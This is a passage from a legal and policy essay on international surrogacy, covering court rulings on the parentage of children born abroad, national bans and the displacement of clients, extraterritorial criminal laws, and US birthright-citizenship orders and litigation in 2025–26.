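5. So the state must allow some legal tie between the child and the people raising her.

None of these judges disputed the first step, and the second is usually true because litigation is slow. The third needs evidence in each case. The Strasbourg judges thought the Mennessons could manage the paperwork, but ruled against France because of the damage to the twins' identity.

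Refusing to recognise parentage can also harm the surrogate, whom a ban on surrogacy is partly meant to protect. In April 2026 a family court in Alicante ordered a Mexican surrogate to pay maintenance to the Spanish father for whom she had carried a child, although she had neither custody of the child nor contact with it. On the blog Conflict of Laws, Nicolás Zambrana-Tévar described this unreported judgment as a result of non-recognition. If a court still treats the woman who gave birth as the mother, it has some reason to give her a mother's financial duties too.

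The strength of the argument's conclusion depends on how much priority the fourth step gives the child's interests. The Convention on the Rights of the Child makes a child's best interests "a primary consideration", which leaves room for others. The judges in *Mennesson* called them paramount, as Hedley did in 2010, though he had not in 2008. If the child's interests are only one primary consideration, a sufficiently serious public interest can outweigh them, and the argument supports only a strong presumption in favour of recognition.

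The premises also show only that the child needs legal parents, not that they must be these adults, unless her interests depend on them in particular. A genetic tie or several years of living together might supply that missing premise. A newborn with neither could in principle have legal parents in a different family.

### Whether this rewards evasion

The French government argued before the European Court of Human Rights that if judges register children born through surrogacy abroad, they tacitly accept that people can knowingly circumvent the law with impunity. Registration is also unfair to couples who obey the ban, since they remain childless or wait to adopt while richer or bolder couples get both the child and the legal status.

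The objection assumes that refusing recognition would deter people, but it can only deter those who know about the risk. The British couple in *Re X & Y* researched extensively before they left, consulting Home Office websites and advice organisations, but learned nothing about the trouble ahead. Hedley gave his judgment in open court so that others would hear of it. The Strasbourg judges had less sympathy for the Mennessons, who in their view must have known that a French court might well rule against them.

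In the most important recent English ruling, *Re Z (Unlawful Foreign Surrogacy: Adoption)* (2025), Sir Andrew McFarlane, the head of the Family Division, tried to make the risk known. Two women living in Britain, both well past child-bearing age, had paid about £120,000 to a clinic in Northern Cyprus, where McFarlane understood surrogacy to be unlawful. The clinic used an anonymous egg donor, an anonymous sperm donor and two Ukrainian surrogates, who gave birth by caesarean section on the same day. The children did not become citizens of Northern Cyprus or Ukraine. The clinic had encouraged one of the intended mothers to sign a form in a language she could not read, which turned out to register her as the mother of both children. The Home Office refused to let the children in, and it took four years for the family to win on human rights grounds and come to England.

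Neither woman was a genetic parent, so they could not get a parental order and applied to adopt instead. The children were happy, well cared for and still stateless, and adoption would make them British. McFarlane called the women's motives "entirely self-centred", noting that one would be in her eighties when the children were in their early teens. He made the adoption orders anyway, and said he did not want the women to think he did so grudgingly.

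McFarlane then warned that judges might refuse an order in a future case, and that the child might then be "permanently State-less and legally parent-less". The government complained that the court had been left with only one realistic option, and said it might oppose such adoptions in future, even if a court was in that position again. McFarlane also endorsed a list of sixteen matters that another judge, Mrs Justice Theis, had drawn up for prospective parents to consider. The list includes the child's nationality at birth.

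The list is probably more useful than the warning. Anyone who reads the whole judgment will see that two people did nearly everything wrong and that the judge still gave them the children, because by then it was plainly best for the children. The next judge will have much the same reasons to give way. She could refuse in an extreme case, perhaps under the exception Hedley left open in 2010. But people have reason to doubt a threat that a judge can carry out only by harming a child. Being stuck in Cyprus for four years may deter people more than anything McFarlane wrote, although the children were stuck there too.

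### Adoption in place of automatic recognition

Courts have looked for a way to give the child a legal parent without simply accepting the foreign certificate. After *Mennesson*, France changed its case law in 2015 to recognise French fathers of children born to surrogates abroad, according to the Council of Europe's *Mennesson v. France*. The change did not cover mothers like Sylvie, who were not genetic parents. The Court of Cassation asked the European Court of Human Rights about these mothers, and it answered in its *Advisory opinion concerning the recognition in domestic law* (2019).

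The opinion covers a child conceived with the intended father's sperm and a donor's egg, whose legal tie to the father the country already recognises. In a passage reproduced by the University of Milan, the judges said that domestic law must then offer some possibility of recognising the intended mother named on the foreign birth certificate. The country need not copy the certificate into its own register, and the American Society of International Law quotes the judges as saying that adoption may serve instead. PILA's *ECtHR delivers first advisory opinion under Protocol No 16 on legal relationship* (2019) adds that the child's best interests call for recognition once the relationship has become a practical reality, and that national authorities decide when it has. Later in 2019, when the twins were nearly nineteen, the Court of Cassation allowed both Mennessons to be registered as their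 parents.

Adoption lets a state examine a particular family before conferring parentage and refuse an unsuitable applicant. But it answers the argument from accomplished fact only if the people concerned are able to adopt. *K.K. and Others v. Denmark*, decided in December 2022, concerned a Danish couple who had twins through a surrogate in Ukraine. Denmark recognised the husband, the genetic father, as the twins' parent. His wife could not adopt them because the couple had paid the surrogate, and Danish law barred adoption when anyone whose consent was required had been paid. The European Court of Human Rights held, by four votes to three, that Denmark had breached the children's right to private life. It found no breach of the wife's own rights.

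In *C v. Italy*, decided in August 2023, the European Court of Human Rights found that Italy had failed a girl by not providing a quick way to establish the legal tie to her genetic father. A surrogate gave birth to her in Ukraine in 2019, after conception with an Italian man's sperm and a donor's egg. Italian officials would not register either intended parent. At the age of four she still had no legal parent in Italy, and the authorities treated her as stateless. The court did not find a breach over the intended mother, because the woman could apply to adopt the girl.

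Adoption only partly answers the objection about evasion. The couple who broke the rules still get the child, with some delay and expense, but the state keeps a say in the outcome and avoids declaring that a contract made abroad can create parentage at home.

It also protects some children better than others. *A Right to the Recognition of Intentional Parenthood?* describes the non-genetic parent's claim as dependent on marriage to the genetic parent, and therefore vulnerable if the relationship breaks down. If the parents separate before the adoption, the child could lose a legal mother, which is the sort of result the argument from accomplished fact was supposed to prevent.

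### Removing the child

Italy took the harsher course with Donatina Paradiso and Giovanni Campanelli. They had official approval to adopt a foreign child, but none became available. After eight failed rounds of fertility treatment, they paid almost €50,000 for a surrogacy in Moscow. The boy was born in February 2011, and the Russian certificate named them as his parents. Paradiso brought him to Italy at the end of April. The Italian consulate reported that the paperwork contained false information, and within a week of his arrival prosecutors had opened a criminal case and asked a court to make him available for adoption.

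Campanelli believed he was the genetic father, but a DNA test that August showed he was not. The clinic later wrote that there had clearly been an error but it could not identify who was responsible. The Italian judges doubted that his sperm had ever reached Moscow. In October, when the boy was nearly eight months old, they ordered social services to take him away, and the couple never learned where he had gone.

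A panel of the European Court of Human Rights first found a violation of Article 8, by five votes to two. The Grand Chamber, which rehears especially important cases, reversed this in January 2017 by eleven votes to six. It accepted that the emotional bonds between the couple and the boy were real, but held that they had no family life in the legal sense because there was no genetic tie, the three had lived together only briefly, and the couple had created the legal uncertainty themselves by breaking Italian law. The couple's private life was affected, but the court gave more weight to the public interests. It held that letting the boy stay with the couple would have been "tantamount to legalising the situation" they had created.

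Removing the child does answer the objection about evasion, since the couple lost him. It also falls within the gap in the argument from accomplished fact, because the boy was young enough to get other legal parents. According to *A Right to the Recognition of Intentional Parenthood?*, states currently have no duty to establish parentage when neither intended parent is genetically related to the child.

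What happened to the boy makes this less convincing. He spent about fifteen months in a children's home before he was placed with a family. In November 2012 the prosecutor, who wanted him adopted, warned that he seemed destined for another separation that would hurt him more than the earlier ones. The following April his guardian told the court that he still had no formal identity. The guardian could not register him for school without complications, and he was entitled only to emergency medical care. For nearly a year and a half after removing him from an unlawful situation, the authorities left him with less legal identity in Italy than his Russian certificate had given him.

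The ruling is also narrower than it looks, because the boy was not an applicant in the Grand Chamber. The judges weighed the adults' rights and considered his interests only as part of that, whereas *Mennesson* had succeeded on the children's own rights. The emphasis on genes can also make the outcome depend on a laboratory's work. If the clinic did mix up the samples, as it said, an employee's mistake may have deprived Campanelli of the kind of claim that won Dominique Mennesson his case.

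Removal also has to happen quickly. The Italian judges reasoned that a baby would recover from losing people he had known for a few months, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted that even a temporary placement with the couple might have settled the case simply because time had passed. That gives parents in the same position a reason to delay or to hide. In *Re Z*, neither woman was a genetic parent, but the children were already four when they reached England, and nobody proposed taking them away.

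## How surrogacy moves when a country closes, and whether bans can follow it abroad

Legislators can act before a child is born, while judges usually see a surrogacy case only afterward. Since 2012, several countries that drew foreign clients have barred them, and a few places whose residents go abroad for surrogacy have made doing so a crime. The closures changed where the births took place, but nobody has shown that they much reduced the number of births. The criminal bans have rarely led to prosecutions.

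### Travelling for a different law

Jurisdiction shopping means choosing to do something in one country because its law permits what another country's law forbids or makes harder. It differs from forum shopping, in which people who already have a dispute pick the court most likely to favour them. A German couple who hire a surrogate in India are jurisdiction shopping, because they have no dispute with anyone yet and are going where surrogacy is lawful.

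In *Circumvention Tourism* (2012), the Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen examined patients who go abroad for a service that is legal there but a crime at home. He distinguished them from patients who want a lower price for something legal in both places and, in *Medical Outlaws or Medical Refugees* (2012), from those who want a shorter queue or a more expert doctor. He left out organ buyers because selling organs is usually illegal in the destination too, and the buyers rely on lax enforcement. One of his examples is a Canadian couple, Jason and Jonathan, who cannot find a surrogate in Canada, where paying one is a crime, and turn to a clinic in Anand, where the Baby Manji and Balaz pregnancies began.

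Jurisdiction shopping is a broader category than Cohen's because it includes people for whom the law at home is only an inconvenience. A British couple can lawfully have a child through an unpaid surrogate in Britain, but they may prefer a country where they can pay her and enforce the contract. People can also have more than one motive. A German couple went abroad to avoid German law, and they saved money by choosing Anand over California.

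### One closure after another

India acted first, in July 2012, when its Home Ministry required foreigners who came for surrogacy to get a medical visa. Applicants had to be a man and a woman who had been married for at least two years, and they needed a letter from their own government confirming that it recognised surrogacy and would admit the child. The letter was a sensible answer to the Balaz case, because it made the intended parents' country commit to admitting the child before the pregnancy. The marriage rule excluded gay couples and single people.

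| Date | Place | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | India | Visa rules excluded gay couples, single people and anyone whose own country would not admit the child |
| 2014–15 | Thailand | The military government cracked down on clinics, and a 2015 statute banned payment and excluded couples with no Thai partner |
| 2015 | Nepal | The Supreme Court halted surrogacy in August, and the cabinet ended it for foreigners in September |
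| 2015 | India | The government told clinics to stop serving foreigners and banned the import of embryos for surrogacy |
| 2016 | Cambodia | The health ministry banned surrogacy by directive |
| 2021 | India | The Surrogacy (Regulation) Act made commercial surrogacy a crime and kept unpaid surrogacy mainly for married Indian couples |
| 2022 | Russia | A new law excluded most foreigners |
| 2023 | Georgia | The government announced a ban on foreign clients from January 2024, but parliament had not passed it by then |

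Thailand closed because of a baby known as Gammy. He and his twin sister were born in December 2013 to a Thai surrogate, Pattaramon Chanbua, who carried them for a couple from Western Australia. The couple took the girl home. Gammy, who had Down syndrome, stayed with Chanbua, and in the summer of 2014 newspapers around the world reported that the couple had abandoned him. In 2016, months after the Thai statute came into force, a family court judge in Western Australia found that they had not abandoned him and that Chanbua had wanted to keep him.

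After each closure, clients and agencies moved to the next open country. When India stopped admitting gay men for surrogacy, many went to Thailand. When Thailand closed, agencies expanded in Nepal and Cambodia, and when Cambodia closed, some moved to Laos. Married heterosexual couples could go to Ukraine or Georgia, neither of which accepted gay couples. More recent destinations include Mexico, Colombia, Kenya and Northern Cyprus.

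Law reformers tended to consider only births in their own country. Rajan, in *Ending Statelessness arising out of Surrogacy in India*, welcomed the bill that later became India's 2021 Act because it would "totally prohibit (and prevent)" statelessness among children born to surrogates there. The Act probably did prevent most such cases in India. But a German couple who would have gone to Anand could go to Kyiv instead, where the child would face the same conflict between a law that recognizes the birth mother as the parent and one that recognizes the intended parents.

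An earlier Indian bill, from 2014, had a better idea, which was to give the child Indian nationality as a backup if the commissioning couple abandoned her or her status was confused. Otherwise she would have received the couple's nationality, though an Indian statute cannot grant German nationality, for example. The bill would also have excluded most foreigners, so few children would have needed the backup.

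A worldwide ban would leave clients with no other country to go to. Pope Francis called for one in 2024, as did the Casablanca Declaration, a 2023 statement by campaigners against surrogacy. Choudhury (2025) observes in *Protecting Human Rights and Family Formation in International Surrogacy Arrangements* that such appeals have not persuaded the countries that provide surrogates. Those countries have a reason to hold out, because each closure elsewhere sends them more clients.

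### Dividing one birth among several countries

The contract, embryo creation, embryo transfer, pregnancy and birth in a surrogacy can take place in different countries. Agencies used this to get around particular rules, as when Indian women went to Nepal to give birth. Some Indian clinics flew Kenyan women to Mumbai for the embryo transfer and back to Nairobi for the birth, so that gay clients never needed an Indian visa. In 2017, Thai customs officers stopped a man at the border with Laos carrying vials of semen in a tank of liquid nitrogen.

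Each extra country adds its own rules on motherhood and nationality, and the children in *Re Z* did not get a nationality at birth from any of the three places involved. Moving the surrogate is especially risky because she may have no local nationality to pass on, as in Nepal. An arrangement that keeps every adult within the law can therefore leave the child worse off than a birth in a single country would have.

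### Pregnancies already under way

A government can close its surrogacy clinics overnight, while some surrogates are still pregnant. Under India's 2015 instructions, officials had to decide case by case whether babies already on the way could leave with their foreign parents. In Thailand, border officers began stopping couples who tried to fly home without the right papers.

A baby girl was born in Bangkok in January 2015, after the crackdown but before the statute. Her father, an American married to a Spanish man, had used his own sperm and a donor's egg. The surrogate refused to sign the passport papers after learning that the couple were gay. The family could not leave Thailand until a court gave the father custody in April 2016.

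Cambodia treated surrogates as offenders. In 2018 police in Phnom Penh arrested 33 pregnant women who had agreed to carry children for Chinese clients in return for money, and prosecutors charged them with human trafficking. Courts released nearly all of them that December on condition that they raise the children to the age of eighteen. This condition at least gave each child someone to look after her, but a ban meant to protect poor women had left some of them with an extra child to support.

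A cut-off date would avoid much of this. If a ban applies only to embryos transferred after it takes effect, children from earlier transfers can leave the country under the rules their parents relied on. But people would rush to begin pregnancies before the deadline, which is probably why governments reacting to a scandal prefer bans that apply at once.

### The babies in the Kyiv hotel

Ukraine closed its borders to foreigners in March 2020 because of Covid-19, though its surrogacy law did not change that year. At the end of April BioTexCom, a large Kyiv clinic, released a video of 46 babies in rows of cots at the Hotel Venice, where nurses cared for them until their parents could come. Ukraine's human rights ombudsman, Liudmyla Denisova, said that about a hundred babies were waiting across the country and that the number could reach a thousand if the restrictions lasted. Newspapers often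 repeated the larger figure, which was a projection. Parents began to arrive within weeks, after their embassies asked Ukraine to let them in.

These babies were stranded, but nobody in Kyiv disputed who should collect them. They were not necessarily stateless, though any with British parents may have been, like the twins X and Y.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a pregnant surrogate was safer abroad, but if she gave birth in Poland, Polish law would make her the child's legal mother. The intended parents therefore had a legal reason to want her to stay in Ukraine or return there.

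### What the numbers can show

Nobody keeps a global register of surrogacy births, and most of the figures are guesses. Rajan cites studies estimating that surrogates have borne more than 25,000 children in India, about half of whom live in the West. He also gives a figure of 3,000 to 6,000 commercial surrogacy births there over a decade. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless many of the children were born earlier or outside the commercial trade.

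American figures are only slightly better. The Washington Examiner's *Chinese surrogacy boom in America raises novel birthright citizenship questions* cites a report published by the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which found that foreigners started nearly 5,000 surrogate pregnancies in the United States in 2020 and that Chinese clients were the largest group. The same article repeats a federal prosecutor's claim of 30,000 Chinese babies and a campaigner's figure of "arguably a million or maybe more", which combines surrogacy with ordinary birth tourism. Nobody can check these figures because American birth certificates do not record the parents' nationality.

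With so little data, other explanations for the movement are worth considering. Price certainly matters. Manji's surrogate received roughly $8,000 in property and cash, plus a small allowance, while a Florida surrogate who contracted with a Chinese client in 2023 says her base pay was to be $50,000. This difference helps explain why people leaving India went to Thailand and Nepal before California, but not why they left India when they did.

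India's 2012 rules offer something close to a test of why clients leave, because they excluded gay men but not married couples. Married couples kept coming until 2015, while gay men went elsewhere. Both groups faced the same prices and clinics but different legal rules, so price and clinic quality are unlikely to explain why gay men left.

Clients left Ukraine in 2022 because of the invasion, while its surrogacy law stayed the same. Law still affected where they went. Georgia gained business partly because, like Ukraine, it recognized the intended parents as the legal parents from birth, so couples could go there without facing a new dispute over motherhood.

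### The same pattern between American states

A surrogacy client rejected by one US state can try another, because each state makes its own surrogacy law. On 8 May 2026 Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida signed a bill against foreign influence, according to WUSF's *DeSantis signs foreign influence crackdown bill* (2026). One section of *An act relating to foreign influence* (2026), in force since 1 July, bars anyone from entering into a surrogacy contract "in this state" if any party is a citizen or resident of a "foreign country of concern", which means China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria or Venezuela. A contract that breaks the rule is void, but the section sets no fine or prison term for the parties. The bill's sponsor, Jenna Persons-Mulicka, cited "alarming reports" about Chinese nationals using surrogates, according to the Miami Herald.

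The words "in this state" are the weak point. Karen Persis, a Florida fertility lawyer whom Townhall quotes from a local broadcaster, expects people to make their agreements in California instead. She says California law can apply even if only the embryo transfer takes place there. California is attractive because its law is firm. Slate (2016) explained that a surrogate there gives up any claim to parenthood if the contract meets the statute's requirements, and the Petrie-Flom Center (2016) reported that a judge had dismissed one surrogate's challenge to that rule.

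Press coverage has tied the Florida limit to a dispute over triplets. Kyla Simpson, who lives in Florida, agreed in 2023 to carry a child for Zhou Chen, a single man in Suzhou, and gave birth to three boys in November 2024. Zhou was not there and, according to The Cut, had not applied for a visa. Simpson took the babies home until he could come. In the spring of 2025 he sent men to collect them, but she refused to hand the boys to strangers. *Whose Babies Are These?* (Darby, 2026), a summary of a long magazine investigation, describes Zhou as still waiting for a visa interview and afraid that she would never let the boys go. One of the boys died of a respiratory infection that August.

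Zhou had paid more than $300,000 by then, and a go-between he trusted had been deceiving him. World Journal's *佛州代孕生3胞胎* ("Triplets by surrogacy in Florida") reports, from court documents, that the man had spent fourteen months inventing progress on the boys' passports. He forged court and travel papers, made images of the children with AI tools, and told Zhou not to contact Simpson directly. On 17 June 2026 a Florida court temporarily placed the two surviving boys with Zhou's lawyers, and the boys went to a suburb of Los Angeles. Simpson and her husband want to adopt them. In July Florida's attorney general intervened and persuaded a judge to bar the boys from leaving the United States while the custody case continues, according to a news report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society.

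Townhall says Simpson worked with a California agency to get round the ban on clients from countries of concern, but the ban came into force more than a year and a half after the birth. An older restriction may be the reason, though this is a guess about motive. Under Florida's *Gestational surrogacy contract* statute (2023), such a contract was binding only if the commissioning couple were legally married, and Zhou was single.

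The new limit also probably would not have helped the triplets. They are American by birth, so they were never at risk of statelessness. The dispute is about who should raise them, and if the contract had been void, a judge would have had to decide that without the main document recording what the adults had agreed. The limit may stop some contracts in Florida, but it does not help a child born under a contract that people signed anyway.

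A surrogate can also move to a jurisdiction whose laws suit her. McKenna West, a nurse in Alaska, was carrying a boy for a California couple, Nausheen Gilkar and Omar Ahmed, when doctors found a severe heart defect. The couple asked for an abortion. West refused, flew to Texas, which bans most abortions, and gave birth there on 12 August 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California couple confront their surrogate in a Texas court* (2026). Texas law may also have given her a claim to the child. A legal scholar told the Texas Tribune (2026) that if a Texas court did not recognise the surrogacy agreement, it would have to apply default rules under which the woman who gives birth is generally the legal parent.

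A California court had declared Gilkar and Ahmed the parents. In September Justice Elena Kagan of the US Supreme Court refused West's emergency request to suspend that order, as KERA News' *U.S. Supreme Court won't intervene in Alaska surrogate's custody battle* (2026) reported. She gave no reasons, and a refusal of this kind does not decide who is right, but it left the California order in place even though the child was born in another state.

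Would-be parents who use a surrogate at home despite a ban can fare worst. KFF Health News' *Before Michigan Legalized Surrogacy, Families Found Ways Around the Ban* describes how a Michigan court denied Tammy and Jordan Myers parental rights to their premature twins, even though the surrogate had carried embryos made from Tammy's eggs and Jordan's sperm.

Florida may restrict surrogacy further. A gay couple living in France hired a surrogate there and asked a Broward County judge to recognise their parental rights before the birth. The judge did so, but questioned whether surrogacy is constitutional. The attorney general has since argued that it is not, calling the practice "akin to slavery" (Axios, 2026). If the attorney general wins, the ban will apply to Floridians and foreigners alike, and both will have reason to consider California instead.

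### The case for punishing citizens who go abroad

An extraterritorial ban punishes a country's own citizens or residents for what they do elsewhere, so choosing a different destination does not exempt them. Cohen concludes that customary international law allows a country to extend its criminal law to its citizens abroad but does not require it to.

It is harder to say whether a country should apply its ban to citizens who go abroad. Cohen starts by assuming that the ban is lawful and morally sound at home. He then imagines a Murder Island, where killing is not a crime. Few people would think a man should escape punishment because he took his victim there first. If a country has good reason to forbid an act, going abroad to do it does not obviously remove that reason. Cohen thinks much depends on what the ban is for and whether the victim is a fellow citizen. He concludes that home countries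 should usually extend bans on female genital cutting, abortion and assisted suicide to citizens who travel, and bans on reproductive technology "to a lesser extent".

The case for applying a ban abroad is weaker for surrogacy than for murder because it is less clear who the victim is. Cohen considers three reasons for banning surrogacy: the child's welfare, the exploitation of surrogates, and the worry that buying and selling reproduction corrupts how people regard women and children.

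The child will live in the home country, so that country has a strong interest in her welfare. But she would not exist without the surrogacy, so it is hard to say the surrogacy harmed her unless her life is very bad. The surrogate is usually a foreigner whose own government allows the arrangement, and a ban from abroad overrides that government's judgment about what she may agree to. The home country can fairly answer that it is only controlling its own citizen's conduct, but it then has to show that the arrangement exploits the surrogate. Of the reasons for a ban, the worry about attitudes applies most easily to surrogacy abroad, because if paying for a baby changes how people at home think about children, it hardly matters where they paid.

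There are also reasons to let people go. Cohen considers the objection that travel can act as a safety valve, letting a divided country keep its ban while those who reject it most strongly go elsewhere. That compromise works only for people who can afford the journey. Cohen's argument also takes the ban's justification for granted, so someone who thinks the ban is wrong can accept everything he says and still oppose extending it.

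Getting evidence is a more practical obstacle. The clinic, the contract and the surrogate are abroad, in a country where nobody has broken the law, and many countries will not help with a prosecution unless the act is also a crime under their own law. Prosecutors are then likely to find male couples more easily than couples of a man and a woman, who may pass as having had the baby themselves.

Fear of prosecution could also harm the child. Parents who need a court order to secure her legal parentage would have to tell a judge about the surrogacy, which amounts to a confession, and some would leave her status unsettled instead.

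### Italy and Australia

Italy had punished surrogacy at home since 2004, with three months to two years in prison and a fine of €600,000 to €1 million. Law 169 of 2024, in force since 3 December that year, extended the same penalties to Italian citizens who commit the offence abroad. Politicians called surrogacy a "universal crime", which is misleading because the law does not apply to an American couple in California, or even to a foreigner who lives in Italy and goes abroad for surrogacy.

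Prosecutors had generally needed a request from the justice minister before pursuing such an offence committed abroad. The law removed that requirement, but it did not make evidence from a foreign clinic easier to get. Criminal law does not apply retroactively, so the clearest cases are pregnancies that began after the law came into force, and the first of those babies were due only in the late summer of 2025. The lack of reported convictions in the law's first months is therefore not evidence of whether it works, and even in late 2026 prosecutors have had only about a year of such births to investigate.

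Parts of Australia have had such bans for much longer. New South Wales, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory each made it an offence for residents to enter into commercial surrogacy abroad, with maximum prison terms of two years, three years and one year respectively. In 2011 a Family Court judge, Garry Watts, referred a Queensland couple who had used a surrogate in Thailand to the state's prosecutors, but no prosecution followed. For well over a decade after that, no parent was reported to have been convicted under these laws, and Australians remained among the main foreign clients in Thailand until it closed. The bans may have deterred some couples, though nobody can count them, but Australians kept going abroad for surrogacy.

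Because these laws apply to residents, a couple can also avoid them by moving to another Australian state before going abroad. Italy's ban applies to citizens, so it is harder to avoid, but it doesn't cover foreigners who live in Italy.

The reluctance to prosecute is understandable, because the offence usually comes to light when the parents are already looking after a baby, and jailing them would punish the baby too. Prosecuting the agencies avoids this, and Italy's law already covers anyone who organises or advertises surrogacy. But the agency may also be abroad. It was a Cambodian court that sentenced the Australian nurse Tammy Davis-Charles to eighteen months in prison in 2017 for arranging surrogacies in Phnom Penh.

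## Safeguards against statelessness: birthplace citizenship and an international treaty

Bans have mostly moved cross-border surrogacy from one country to another, so a country that wants to prevent statelessness also needs rules that protect children once they are born. It can give its nationality to everyone born on its soil, or it can agree with other countries to accept one another's decisions about parentage. The United States has had birthplace citizenship in its constitution since 1868, although President Donald Trump has been trying to withhold it from some children born to surrogates. The agreement on parentage exists only as a draft treaty, and in March 2026 governments decided not to take it further for now.

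### Why American surrogacy has not left children stateless

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution gives citizenship to anyone born in the country and "subject to the jurisdiction thereof". An official applying this rule needs to know where the child was born and, in rare cases, whether a parent is a foreign diplomat. The official does not have to decide who the mother is, a question Indian officials could not settle for Manji.

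Citizenship also brings a passport. In Mondaq's *US Administration Causes Considerable Uncertainty For Intended Parents*, British lawyers call the American passport "the golden ticket home" for most families because it has been quick and easy to get. A British passport application from overseas generally takes at least a few months, according to another law firm's briefing (Mondaq, 2026).

The passport resolves few of the child's legal problems in the country where she will live. An American baby can usually enter France or Japan as a visitor, but she has no citizen's right to stay, and the people raising her may have no legal tie to her. The Mennesson twins were American throughout the nearly nineteen years it took them to get two legal parents in France.

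Most countries don't grant citizenship based on birthplace alone. Canada, Mexico and much of Latin America give it to nearly everyone born there, but India, Thailand, Nepal, Cambodia, Ukraine and Georgia do not, and many clients went to those countries because they could not afford surrogacy in California. The 1961 Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness requires member countries to grant nationality by birthplace only to children who would otherwise have none.

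### The January 2025 order and *Trump v. Barbara*

On 20 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14160, which directed federal agencies to stop recognising some American-born children as citizens. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), the order applied to children whose mother was in the country unlawfully or only temporarily, if the father was neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

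The order did not mention surrogacy. It defined a mother as a child's female "biological progenitor", and the Washington Examiner pointed out that the White House had not explained the phrase. If it meant the surrogate, most of these children would have kept their citizenship, since she is usually American. If it meant the woman who supplied the egg, their citizenship was still unclear, because a woman who stayed in Shanghai during the birth was neither lawfully nor unlawfully in the United States. Federal courts blocked the order before it took effect, so nobody had to settle the question.

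On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Barbara* that the order violated the Fourteenth Amendment. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five of the nine justices, read "jurisdiction" in its ordinary sense, as the power of the United States to govern the people in its territory, and not as something close to allegiance, as the government wanted. Temporary visitors and people without papers have to obey American law, so their children born there are citizens. Roberts traced the rule to English common law and concluded that the Amendment's framers had wanted "to put the great question of citizenship beyond the legislative power".

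Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed that the order was unlawful, but only because it violated a statute that uses the same words as the Amendment. He thought Congress could change that statute. Justices Clarence Thomas, Neil Gorsuch and Samuel Alito dissented. The vote was six to three against the order but five to four on the Constitution. If someone who shared Kavanaugh's view replaced one of those five justices, Congress might be able to narrow birthplace citizenship by ordinary legislation.

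### The August 2026 orders

Trump signed two more orders on 6 August 2026. One of them, Executive Order 14418, *Continuing to Protect the Meaning and Value of American Citizenship* (White House, 2026), forbids federal agencies to issue documents recognising a person's citizenship, or to accept such documents from a state, if neither parent is a citizen and the case falls into one of four categories. Three categories cover parents who belong to designated terrorist groups, parents who work for foreign governments, and births in certain American territories. The fourth covers parents who bought access to citizenship or obtained it by fraud, and expressly includes parents who "engage in a commercial transaction with a surrogate present in the United States".

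The order's legal basis is thin. It relies on a passage in *Barbara* saying that citizenship extends to children "for whom no extraterritorial fiction applie[s]", and Vladeck observes in *Birthright Citizenship Redux* that the legal case depends entirely on those six words. The fiction treats an ambassador as though he had never left his own country, which is why his child born in the United States does not become American. It is hard to see how it could cover a baby whose birth mother lives in Ohio and whose parentage an American judge has decided. A judge has forbidden the Florida triplets to leave the country, which shows that they are under American jurisdiction.

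IMI Daily's *Trump Signs Two More Executive Orders Against Birthright Citizenship* suggests that the surrogacy clause rests on an analogy with fraud, since the government can already revoke a naturalisation obtained by deception. But paying a surrogate is legal in much of the United States and involves no deception, and the citizenship belongs to the child, who has not paid anyone. IMI Daily adds that the order gives families no procedure for contesting an official's finding that a commercial transaction took place.

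The order never defines "parent", so the question of who counts as the mother arises again. If a surrogate who is an American citizen counts as a parent, the child has a citizen parent and is exempt from the order. The surrogacy clause would then cover very few children. To give it much effect, agencies have to treat the foreign clients as the parents and the surrogate as legally unrelated to the child. Many American courts do that, but many of the clients' own governments do not, and a child could lose her nationality because of the difference.

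The companion order, number 14419, lets officials refuse visas for birth tourism. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO 14419* (2026), the definition covers entering the country on a temporary visa to give birth and helping a foreign national to do so. Intended parents seem to fall outside it, because they travel to collect a baby born to a surrogate who usually lives in the country. However, lawyers were not sure that border officers would agree.

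Neither order made an exception for pregnancies already under way, and some of the surrogates were due to give birth that month. According to Mondaq (2026), a British briefing, the head of the American Bar Association's family law section advised that clients with a pregnancy in progress should find someone in the United States who could look after the baby if the clients could not enter the country, and that lawyers should consider which new contracts and embryo transfers could wait.

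### The lawsuits

Judge Deborah Boardman, in the federal court in Maryland, blocked part of the order on 2 September 2026. In *CASA v. Trump PI Opinion 2026* (2026) she wrote that its categories "bear little to no resemblance" to the narrow exceptions the Supreme Court had recognised. But she had to decide only whether the order was likely to be unconstitutional for the people in the lawsuit. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO Continuing to Protect the Meaning and Value of American Citizenship* (2026) describes them as children whose parents were in the United States unlawfully or temporarily. A client who never left Suzhou is neither kind of parent, so the injunction may not have protected his child.

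The agencies went ahead with their guidance in early September. Where they could not confirm that a parent was a citizen, they planned to ask for a sworn statement under penalty of perjury. The Department of Homeland Security warned that children who did not qualify as citizens might be subject to removal from the country. Law360's *DOJ Urges Judge To Lift Block On Birthright Citizenship Order* reported that the government asked Boardman in October to lift her injunction. The government argued that the new guidance applied only to future births, so the families who had sued no longer had grounds for complaint.

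A second lawsuit, *Nathan v. Trump*, dealt with surrogacy directly. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups filed it in Washington on 28 September. RadarOnline's *Donald Trump's Citizenship Crackdown Put American-Born Babies at Risk of Deportation* (2026), a tabloid report that cites court documents, describes three of the families. An Australian couple had their second child through a surrogate in October, a couple living in Monaco were trying to get a passport for their newborn, and a Canadian man and his husband were expecting twins in January 2027.

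Judge Christopher Cooper ruled for the families on 25 November. OhmyNews' *미국 법원, 트럼프 '출생시민권 제한' 새 행정명령 또 제동* ("US court again halts Trump's new order restricting birthright citizenship") gives the fullest account. Cooper found that a child born to a surrogate is subject to American law like any other child, and that *Barbara* had already confirmed the citizenship of temporary visitors' children. He concluded that the order "almost certainly" violated both the Constitution and the immigration statute. He barred three agencies from applying the order to children born since 6 August who have no citizen parent and fall into any of its categories except the one about territories. El Cronista's *Trump loses another court battle over U.S. citizenship* (2026) notes that the injunction does not cover the children of accredited diplomats.

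At the end of November 2026, the surrogacy clause had been written but was not in force. Both injunctions are preliminary, so neither judge has made a final decision. The government has said it will appeal, and Cooper refused to suspend his injunction during the appeal. Given *Barbara*, the government will probably lose, unless a higher court finds a relevant difference between a temporary visitor and a client who paid a surrogate.

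### Citizens without papers

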